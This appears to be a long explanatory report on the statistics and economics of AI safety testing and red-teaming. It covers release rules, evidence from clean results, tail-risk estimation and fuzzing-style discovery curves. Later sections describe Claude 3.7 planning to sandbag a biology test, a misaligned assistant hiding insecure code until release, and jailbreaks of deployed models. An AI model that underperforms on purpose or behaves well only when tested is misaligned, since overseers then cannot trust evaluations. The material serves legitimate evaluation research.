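The order of testing affects the cost because a second result can change the decision by itself only if the first run raised a flag. In that case, the second run is worth 1.0 point. If each run costs the equivalent of 0.5 points, a second run is worth buying after a flag, but a routine second run isn't worth buying on its own.

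More testing can reduce the value of an oversight programme if the developer uses a bad release rule. The figures in the table assume the best rule for each number of runs. If the developer instead holds a model back after any flag, which sounds more cautious, two runs are worth 2.52 points, less than one run, and five runs are worth only 0.61. Each extra run is another chance for a safe model to be flagged, and after five runs about 41% of safe models have been flagged at least once.

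### When a small amount of information is worthless

In the example with a loss of 20, returns increase before they diminish. One run is worth nothing, but two runs are worth 0.55 points because two flags together are strong enough evidence to stop the release.

Economists have argued about how general this is. Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that a small amount of information can have zero marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, described Radner and Stiglitz's model as seemingly general, but noted that the pair also gave examples outside its assumptions where returns diminish. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traced much of the problem to how information is measured. He measured it by how far the results are expected to move the decision-maker's beliefs. If the decision-maker can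 choose the most useful information of each size, the first small amount always has some value and returns never increase, but if it gets the least useful, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

A developer usually has some choice over what its tests detect. Suppose the loss is 20 and the developer replaces the original test with one that catches only 30% of unsafe models but wrongly flags just 1% of safe ones. By the standard measure, the expected fall in entropy, the new test conveys about half as much information. But about 61% of the models it flags are unsafe, so the developer would hold flagged models back. This makes the new test worth about 0.2 points, while the original was worth nothing. Designing a test around the decision can be a better use of money than running a general test more often.

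### If the developer will release anyway

If a developer will release a model whatever a test shows, the test can help only by leading to repairs. Suppose a repair loses 3 points through delay and halves the earlier example's 90-point loss from an unsafe model. Repairing every model would avert 2.25 points of loss on average, less than the 3 points lost to delay. Repairing only flagged models averts 1.8 points on average and loses 0.4 to delay, so the test is worth 1.4 points, about half its value to a developer willing to withhold a model.

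If the repair cost only 1 point, the developer should make it without waiting for a test, and the test would be worth 0.4 points. If the repair cost nothing, the test would be worth nothing, because the developer would repair everything whatever the result.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, proved a similar result for firms running AI agents. When engineers can't make repairs, or make them on a schedule fixed in advance, an evaluation programme brings no benefit, so its net value is minus its cost. The value is highest between these extremes. For example, if two components are faulty and engineers have time to repair only one, the value of knowing which is worse is the difference between their shortfalls.

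Zhang and Esposito also studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight, and the firm changed the live agent's behaviour three times. This doesn't mean that most of the scores were wasted, since one change can draw on several batches, and the study had no unevaluated agent for comparison. But almost fourteen weeks passed between the first change and the second, and the agent also drifted between changes. They estimate that it took about five weeks after a score for the uncertainty to grow as large as the biggest shift they saw around any deliberate change. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden movements.

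When sampling error is small, the model's best interval between test batches is √(2c/(κq)), where c is the cost of a batch, κ is the cost of uncertainty and q is the rate of drift. An agent that drifts four times as fast therefore needs testing twice as often.

### Other people's decisions

But a test can inform decisions other than whether to release a model. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) note in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that testing organisations often want to learn why systems are becoming more dangerous, predict future sources of risk or investigate ways to reduce it. A regulator, a customer or the team building the next model can also use a failed test as a warning.

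The reply is right, and the theory can accommodate it by counting those decisions too. But the theory still rules out defending a test on the grounds that information is always good to have. Whoever defends the test has to be able to name a person who might act differently because of the result, and say roughly what that would be worth.

A test's value to the company differs most from its value to the public when outsiders bear the harm. Suppose an unsafe release would do 90 points of harm to the world but only 20 to the company. The test is worthless to the company because it would release a flagged model anyway. If it held flagged models back, the public would be 2.65 points better off. Better estimates won't close this gap, because the company isn't miscalculating, but a rule or a liability might.

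But a test that outsiders rely on can change what companies submit. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) considers a regulator that approves any model that passes a statistical test. Providers have an incentive to submit a bad model whenever its chance of wrongly passing, multiplied by the reward for approval, exceeds the cost of applying. If a test misses 20% of unsafe models, for instance, providers would profit on average from submitting one when approval is worth more than five times the cost of applying. The 5% prior in the example would then be too low, because the test would have attracted more unsafe models.

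### Testing for rising danger

The release example has one model and two possible states. Bova and colleagues consider a series of increasingly capable models and ask how soon a developer would notice that one had crossed a danger threshold. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale and let the sensitivity of testing, r, vary along it. Their estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test has detected. If the model's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests have detected the crossing is

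1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level help detect that the model has crossed the threshold. If the model is one level past it, the chance of detection is 39% with a constant sensitivity of 0.5 per level and 86% with a sensitivity of 2.

In one illustration by Bova and colleagues, danger rises by one level per period on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. Making the tests four times as sensitive cuts the expected delay in detection from 1.5 periods to 0.5. If evaluators run out of resources and testing becomes very weak above level 6, the chance of never detecting that danger has crossed the threshold rises from just under 10% to about 40% with the less sensitive tests. With the more sensitive tests, it is still only about 10%.

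They conclude that a fixed budget should cover both tests near the estimated level of current models and tests for more severe dangers. A developer that tests only near the current level increasingly underestimates danger as models improve. One that tests only at a distant threshold gets little warning that models are approaching it. Starting late is also expensive, because the developer must build the same tests in less time and with less evidence about the trend.

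These results describe accuracy, but the model doesn't put a value on it. A delay of 1.5 periods matters only if someone would have acted sooner. Bova and colleagues list dismissed warnings and training that continues regardless among the barriers to effective testing. They also assume that tests never give false alarms, which removes the 0.95-point loss from the release example. Their numbers are illustrative, and the team found it hard to infer real sensitivities from published evaluations.

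### How much testing a regulator can require

European law requires a similar weighing of benefits and costs. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, but the principle of proportionality limits what a regulator can demand of them. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., *Science*, 2026) applies that principle to model testing, drawing on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office.

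On their account, a required evaluation has to pass three legal checks:

- It must be suitable, which means informative enough about the risk. They look for realistic conditions, sensitivity to changes in performance, a close connection to the risk and sound measurement.
- It must be necessary, so no equally effective evaluation may impose a smaller burden. The burden includes computing power, time, staff and intrusion into the provider's business.
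- It must be balanced, meaning that the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

The paper illustrates the checks with three methods for testing whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model strong hints, such as the code containing the flaw. A model that fails even with these hints is unlikely to succeed in practice, but passing is only weak evidence that it would. BountyBench is closer to experts' working conditions and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. Each method is the cheapest way to reach some level of effectiveness, so the necessity check eliminates none of them.

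Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the cheapest method and moving to the others if the results are inconclusive or worrying. The release example supports this, since the second run was worth 1.0 point after a flag but 0.14 points when done routinely.

The two approaches differ on when to stop testing. Mougan and colleagues would continue until evaluators are sufficiently confident in their estimate of the risk, which they link to the precautionary principle in EU law. Under value-of-information theory, testing would stop once no affordable test could change anyone's decision, even if the risk remained very uncertain. The legal approach has the advantage that a regulator can apply it without knowing a company's release rule, which the company might misstate. But it still lacks a way to measure informational value or weigh it against burden, and Mougan and colleagues present both as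 open research problems.

### Whether AI models pay for evidence

AI agents increasingly make such decisions themselves. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether four models would check for safety problems before deploying a system. Each scenario cast the model as a professional in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. The model could inspect the available evidence or deploy at once. If it inspected, it saw a finding and chose whether to halt, proceed or partly fix the problem. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150 and halting earned nothing.

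Tafveez built 900 scenarios by varying the field, the chance of a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), its severity, the cost of inspection and how the evidence was presented. Each model went through every scenario five times. When a scenario offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%.

Severity had the largest effect, raising o3's inspection rate from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for severe ones. Raising the stated probability from 10% to 70% had a much smaller effect, increasing inspection by 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet, while Opus's rate stayed near its maximum.

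In theory, the probability of a problem should matter more. If every problem would cause a failure and inspection always revealed it, inspecting would be worth 150 points times the probability, or 15 points at 10% and 105 at 70%. Inspection deducted up to 60 points, so a model maximising its score would skip a 60-point inspection at 10% and choose it at 70%. In theory, a model also has little reason to inspect when past problems were only documentation errors that affected nobody, since the finding would hardly change the decision. Opus still inspected in 85% of those runs. That habit wastes some points, but it is safer than o3's if the description of past problems is wrong.

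In a further experiment on 50 selected scenarios, every model inspected every time when inspection was free and created no obligations. When inspection cost 60 points, Opus inspected 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 33%, Sonnet 32% and o3 18%. Tafveez also tested whether models avoided inspecting because they would have to fix what they found. With free inspection, o3 inspected only 40% of the time when a finding could delay or cancel the project, but 86% of the time when it still had to fix any problem but the project could not be cancelled. The threat to the payoff seems to have deterred o3 more than the duty to fix did.

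Opus halted after 53.0% of its inspections and Sonnet after 74.1%. Tafveez took this as evidence that seeking information and responding to it are separate traits. The comparison is not quite fair, because Opus also inspected many trivial cases where proceeding was the right choice. Both models halted every time the finding called for it.

The scenarios presented inspection as an explicit option with a price, so they don't test whether a model would notice on its own that evidence was missing. The most severe problems also involved discrimination and legal exposure, so the effect of severity partly reflects the type of harm. Even so, a developer that lets agents decide when to run safety checks should measure how they make that choice, because the four models inspected at very different rates although all of them usually justified their decisions in terms of expected value.

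## What a clean test result can show about rare harms

A developer that runs 300 independent tests and sees no failures can be 95% confident that its model fails less than about 1% of the time. This follows from the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3/n when n independent tests produce no failures.

A model with harm rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a model with a harm rate above 3/n has a more than 95% chance of failing at least one test.

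The limit falls more slowly as tests accumulate. The first 1,000 clean tests bring it down to 0.3%, the next 1,000 to 0.15% and the 1,000 after that only to 0.1%. Supporting a claim that the model fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million clean tests. If one of n tests fails, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The true rate may be far below the limit, so how worried a developer should be also depends on what they believed before testing.

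### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should move a developer between two hypotheses. Either the model has harm rate p, or it is safer and has harm rate rp, where r is less than 1. Kaur usually sets r to 0.5, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance that the riskier model passes every test, divided by the chance that the safer one does:

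Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

The developer updates its odds that the model is the riskier one by multiplying them by Λ. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in *bits*. One bit halves the odds, two bits quarter them, and zero bits leave them unchanged. A developer that starts with a 50% probability that the model is the riskier one and receives one bit of reassurance should lower that probability to 33%.

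The table gives the evidence from a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Harm rate of the riskier model | Evidence from a clean result | Chance that the model is the riskier one, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.8 bits | 7% |
| 1 in 200 | 1.9 bits | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.38 bits | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 bits | 49.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 bits | 49.9% |

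At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the riskier model would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a clean result is strong evidence that the tested model is not the riskier one. At 1 in 100,000, both models would almost always pass, so the developer learns almost nothing from a clean result.

To find the number of tests needed, Kaur sets a target τ for the likelihood ratio and solves for n:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

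Halving the odds (τ = 0.5) takes 138 clean tests at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 13,862 at 1 in 10,000. Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as the most anyone could feasibly run. With that many tests, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the riskier model's harm rate is below about 1 in 70,000. This threshold also depends on how much the two models differ. It rises to about 1 in 14,000 if the safer model fails 90% as often as the riskier one, and falls only to about 1 in 144,000 if the safer model never fails.

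The right target depends on the decision the test informs. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is the riskier one, and would release it if that chance fell to 10%. A clean result has to cut the odds from 1:4 to 1:9, a factor of 2.25. That takes about 1,620 tests if the riskier model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 162,000 if it is 1 in 100,000.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, one failure in 520 prompts provides about 25 times as much evidence as none. At 1 in 100, Kaur finds the clean result stronger by a factor of 1.4, but at that rate a single failure is also evidence for the safer model, because the riskier one would be expected to fail about five times. The failure still proves that the model can produce the harm, and it gives the developer something to repair.

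### Better detection or more tests

The same arithmetic applies to a red-teaming campaign. If the campaign succeeds against a share q₁ of unsafe models and a share q₀ of safe ones, a campaign that finds nothing provides log₂[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)] bits of evidence that the model is safe.

| Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | Evidence when one campaign finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
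| 90% | 10% | 3.2 bits |
| 50% | 10% | 0.8 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 0.6 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits |

When a red team with a 90% success rate fails to break a model, the failure is informative only if the team usually fails against safe models. The attack success rate alone therefore shows little about how informative a clean result is.

Improving a campaign can be a better use of money than repeating it. Running the 50% campaign twice, with a fresh team each time, doubles the evidence to 1.7 bits. Improving it until it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models yields nearly four times the evidence of a single run of the original campaign. Kaur concludes that for harms below the boundary, developers should invest in better discrimination instead of larger benchmarks. A more sensitive judge can also help by flagging borderline outputs, which are more common than clear harms, but the developer then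 has to work out how these relate to the harm it cares about.

Kaur calculates that, at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match the 3.2 bits of information from one good red-teaming campaign. That comparison is fair only if both methods test the same two hypotheses. A campaign may show whether a model has a serious weakness without showing whether its harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000.

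The success rates in the table are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure q₁, a developer needs a reference model that it knows to be unsafe. Laboratories often build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Trials are also easy to overcount, since an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial.

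### More prompts or more samples of each prompt

With a budget for 9,000 responses, a developer can test 9,000 prompts once each or 90 prompts 100 times each. Repeating a prompt matters because a model's answers vary by chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

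These percentages count requests, not responses. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, sending it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of producing at least one. The 74% is therefore compatible with a very low harm rate per response, and it matters most where an attacker can easily keep retrying.

Testing many wordings of a request also matters, because small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective as an attack. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer at about 1 in 8 million with the original wording. With the worst rewording, it was 28%. Ten thousand samples of the original wording would almost certainly have included no harmful answers.

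Repeated samples also add less evidence than new prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of samples per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. Kaur applies this correction to benchmarks built from families of similar prompts. For 90 prompts and an assumed correlation of 0.1, it gives these figures:

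| Samples per prompt | Total responses | Roughly equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 1,800 | 621 |
| 50 | 4,500 | 763 |
| 100 | 9,000 | 826 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 900 |

A developer that saw no failures in 9,000 responses and applied the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%. After the correction, the limit is closer to 0.4%.

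Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found a similar flattening in a study of four models and 90 prompts. Beyond about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, more sampling did little to improve the estimates. Broadwater put the cost of testing 225 prompts at about $0.06 with three samples each and $0.95 with fifty. At that price, 100,000 scored responses would cost about $8, so tests of short chat replies are limited by the supply of realistic, varied prompts rather than by computing power. Tests in which a model works for hours as an agent cost far more, so the price of each run limits them too.

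Broadwater also reports that shallow testing hid large differences between models. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3N-E4B scored 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1 with three samples per prompt, but failed 7.8% and 19.5% of the time with a hundred. The extra samples alone can't explain the gap between the two tests, since they make the average failure rate more precise without systematically raising it. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because an answer that didn't clearly refuse earned half credit in the shallow test but counted as a full failure in the deep one. Giving Gemma half credit for such answers in the deep test would still put it at only about 0.88, so the judging probably differed in some other way too.

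### Estimating failures too rare to appear

Kaur's boundary applies to tests in which failures occur at their natural rate. *Importance sampling* makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate for the increase. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, collected its harmful responses, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a certain response 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure.

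This method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack, and it relies on an AI judge to recognise harm.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the altered model instead of steering it, and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In their most easily checked setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even with training included. They used two small models and artificial events whose true probabilities they could verify. They also warn that the altered model may never reach some routes to a failure. The estimate is then too low, and nothing in the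 samples shows the error.

Both methods reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the risk from a given prompt. A developer also needs to know about prompts it hasn't tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt elicits the harmful behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears during testing, and then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the risk from untried prompts.

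The extrapolation relies on a regular pattern among the most dangerous prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of e⁻¹⁶, about 1 in 9 million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of e⁻⁸, about 1 in 3,000. A tenfold increase in prompts has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of e⁻², or 14%. The developer can therefore forecast a serious failure even if, as is likely, its tests produced none.

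Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were.

They also used forecasts to divide a red-teaming budget between a cheap attacking model and one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, a modest gain over the 54% achieved by always choosing the option that won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100 in the probability they achieved, which is when a wrong choice matters most, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

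The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the test set is large enough to reveal the pattern. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that these assumptions can fail badly. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

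Such forecasts can fail because a rare type of prompt is missing from the test set. In an experiment where models had to keep a password secret, Schwarzer and Niekum made 0.32% of the prompts specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. If common prompts carry little information about the rare type, no extrapolation method can make up for its absence. Finding the missing type through red-teaming would help more than testing another thousand prompts of familiar kinds.

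Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its worst failures follow the forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment, and a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. But making a model more predictable doesn't necessarily make it safer. When they trained without a safeguard against raising the risk, the forecasts improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

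### When tests differ from real use

A clean test result applies only to the kinds of input in the tests. If a model gives dangerous answers only in Welsh, a million clean tests in English will not reveal the problem. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

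A deeper problem is that a model that recognises tests may behave differently when nobody is testing it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a biology test given to Claude 3.7, with documentation stating that a high score would prevent the model's deployment. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that this was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly. Its correct answers are therefore weak evidence of what it would have done without that suspicion.

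Kovařík and colleagues consider a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant, releases it only if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would write insecure code on purpose. If a misaligned assistant did so at random 1% of the time, a clean result would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant instead recognised every test and behaved well until release, a clean result would leave the chance at 50%.

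Suppose instead that the assistant can't distinguish tests from real use, and behaves as if it were trying to cause as many failures as possible after release. Its best strategy is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it causes about ten failures after release. A clean result lowers the company's estimate of the chance that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to only about 27%.

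Running 10,000 tests would not lower that belief any further, but it would reduce harm by forcing a misaligned assistant to behave well more often. The assistant's best strategy would be to misbehave about once in 10,000 tasks. That would again give it a 37% chance of passing, but it would cause about one failure in use instead of ten.

That benefit can disappear if the model sometimes sees a clear sign of real use, such as a payment that actually goes through. A misaligned model can then behave well until it sees the sign, and no number of tests without it will catch the model. If the only revealing signs are ones that appear in tests, the model may mistake a test without them for real use and misbehave, and running more tests makes this more likely. A developer that doesn't know which signs its model can detect may gain more by making 1,000 tests realistic than by adding 10,000 of the kind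 it already has.

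## How fast red-teaming runs out of new findings

A red team usually finds its first few failures quickly and takes longer over each new one. The size of this slowdown determines whether another week of the team's time is worth paying for. Software testers have measured the slowdown far more thoroughly than AI developers have. Much of their data comes from *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to another program to try to make it crash.

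### Faults in software

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent testing almost 300 open-source programs. Finding the same faults twice as fast took twice as many machines, but the number of machines needed grew exponentially with each additional fault found in the same time. If two machines found one more fault than a single machine did, the next fault would take about four machines and the one after that about eight.

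The result about speed comes largely from their method. They simulated larger fleets by dividing the times recorded in real campaigns, so doubling the machines halved the time by construction. The exponential growth in the computing needed to find new faults is a real finding, and the true amount needed is probably higher, because they assumed that machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead.

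Their explanation is that a program has a few faults that are easy to trigger and many that are very hard. If a random test triggers fault i with probability pᵢ, then n tests find on average Σ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ] faults. Suppose a program has six faults. A test has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering the first, a 1 in 100 chance of triggering the second, and so on down to 1 in a million for the sixth.

| Tests | Faults found, on average |
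|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 |

At each stage, the tester has almost certainly found the more common faults and has almost no chance of finding the much rarer ones, so running ten times as many tests finds about one more fault. With ten times as many machines, the tester would still find the first 2.7 faults in a tenth of the time.

The pattern depends on how the probabilities are distributed. Böhme and Falk note that it fails if all faults are equally likely or only one is left. It would also fail if rarer faults were much more numerous, say ten at 1 in 100 and a hundred at 1 in 1,000, because new findings would keep coming for far longer. Real curves can also be uneven. On Wireshark, a network traffic analyser, 64 machines reached no more of the program's code than eight did. On libxml2, a library for reading XML files, progress unexpectedly sped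 up partway through, so a flat stretch doesn't prove that a search is finished.

### The chance that the next test finds something new

A tester mid-campaign doesn't know how likely each type of failure is, but can estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows the method from ecologists, who estimate how many insect species in a rainforest their samples have missed. Each test corresponds to a captured insect, and each type of failure to a species.

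The *discovery probability* is the chance that the next test reveals a type of failure not seen before. The usual estimate, called the Good–Turing estimate, is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 12 types have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests, the estimate is 1.2%.

This works because a test picked at random from the 1,000 has a 12 in 1,000 chance of being the only one that showed its type, in which case the other 999 would have missed that type. One further test should have about the same chance of showing a new type. The estimate is rough, because the count of 12 could easily have been 8 or 16.

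Böhme checked such estimates on six security-critical programs, using a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as tests accumulated, even though his fuzzer learned from earlier inputs and so did not sample at random. Human red-teamers adapt much more than a fuzzer, so the estimates may be less reliable for them.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type of failure. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 tests failed. If the developer treats every wording as its own type, all 60 are unique and the estimate is 6%. If it groups them by underlying weakness, it may find 12 types that appeared only once, which gives an estimate of 1.2%. If it sorts them into five broad kinds of harm, each seen several times, the estimate is zero. For budgeting, it is most useful to count two failures as the same type if one fix removes both, because the second then requires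 no further work.

When no test has failed, the estimate is also zero, and the upper limits for clean results are a better guide.

### When to stop

Let U be the discovery probability, V the average harm averted by finding and repairing a new type of failure, minus the cost of the repair, and c the cost of a test. Another test is worth running as long as

U × V > c

Suppose V is $5,000 and a test costs $10. When the discovery probability U is 1.2%, the next test is worth $60, so the developer should continue until U falls to 0.2%, where a test is worth the $10 it costs. If findings follow the pattern in the table, the number of types seen once stays at about 12, because new rare types replace those that turn up again. U then reaches 0.2% after 6,000 tests. The extra 5,000 tests cost $50,000 and reveal about 21 new types, worth roughly $107,000. Doubling the total to 12,000 tests would cost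 another $60,000 and reveal only about eight more types, worth roughly $42,000.

Stopping after 6,000 tests assumes that later discoveries matter as much as earlier ones. When harm comes from accidents in ordinary use, later discoveries usually matter less, because a failure that is rare in testing is also rare in use. If V is inversely proportional to the number of tests, the developer should stop after about 2,450. Deliberate misuse is different because someone who learns of a rare jailbreak can use it every time. The same discovery curve can therefore justify more than twice as much testing for misuse as for accidents.

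A small chance of a very severe finding can outweigh everything else. If one new type in 1,000 would help someone cause a loss of $100 million, that adds $100,000 to V, and the developer should continue until the discovery probability is about 1 in 10,500. The count of types seen once doesn't measure severity, so the stopping point may depend mostly on a guess about severity.

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* gives a version of the rule that doesn't need an estimate of U. A company multiplies the cost of responding to a publicly known vulnerability by the chance that an unrepaired bug will become known or be exploited, then subtracts the cost of handling the bug internally. With invented figures of $100,000, 20% and $5,000, the result is $15,000. The company keeps testing until it has spent that much without finding a potentially exploitable bug, and resets the running total to zero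 whenever it finds one.

The rule includes only the company's own costs, so a company that follows it will stop too early for the public if users bear most of the harm. The rule also helps determined attackers. Microsoft points out that state-backed groups that don't need to make a profit will keep searching after a cost-conscious company has stopped.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has released a tool called optstop that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. That suits evaluations, which are meant to produce estimates, but a red team may still have good reason to continue after it knows its discovery probability precisely.

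### New searchers and repaired models

A low discovery probability means that this search is unlikely to find anything new soon, but many faults may remain. Suppose a program has ten faults that each appear once in 1,000 tests and ten that each appear once in 10 million. After 20,000 tests, the tester has almost certainly found the first ten and none of the others. The estimated discovery probability is correctly close to zero, yet half the faults remain. Microsoft argues that no method of extrapolation can solve this problem, because the rarer faults have no visible effect on the discovery curve until testing has run long enough to reach them.

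Someone who searches differently may reach the next finding much sooner. Microsoft describes sophisticated fuzzers that seemed to have found all the bugs in a product, until someone ran a new five-line fuzzer and found many more good ones. The chance of finding a bug therefore seems to depend more on the fuzzer than on the product, and twelve different fuzzers running for a month should do better than one running for a year. This argument is based on experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it agrees with Littlewood and colleagues' mathematical result that mixing methods usually works better than repeating one.

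Claude Fable 5 may be an example of one group of red-teamers missing what another finds. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty found no universal jailbreak. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports that shortly after the launch, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that led the US Commerce Department to impose export controls, and that the model was temporarily unavailable worldwide. It isn't clear whether this jailbreak was universal, but a discovery probability calculated from the bounty would have estimated how likely bounty participants were to find something new, not how likely Amazon's researchers were to do so.

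Anthropic brought the model back with an updated classifier that it said blocked the specific exploit more than 99% of the time. Checking a repair against a known exploit takes much less effort than finding out whether the repair has opened new gaps. The old counts are little help in finding those gaps because they describe the model before the repair. After a significant repair, a developer should rerun its old tests and start a new count of the types of finding seen only once.

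Safeguards can change unevenly between versions of a model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 with jailbreaks that experts had helped to assemble. Ten jailbreaks worked reliably for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none did on Grok 4.5, but the newer version was at least as vulnerable in the other four areas they tested.

### A discovery curve for a language model

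*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the few comparable curves for a language model. Its automated search of GPT-OSS-20B found 47 vulnerabilities with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a limit of 2,000, and 52 with no limit. The unlimited search used about 4,700 prompts, judging by the reported efficiency.

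The first 1,000 prompts produced 4.7 findings per hundred and the second 1,000 added only 0.2, though the average over all 2,000 was still about 2.5. After the first 1,000 prompts, each doubling added two or three findings, which resembles the pattern in software. But three totals are too few to establish a law, and a difference of two findings could easily be chance.

Three human experts found 12 vulnerabilities with the same number of prompts. That comparison favours automation, because experts usually run out of time before they use up their prompts.

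### Choosing which attack to try next

A red team with a library of known attacks has to decide which to try first. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler can learn about an unfamiliar machine only by using pulls that could have gone to the one that has paid best so far.

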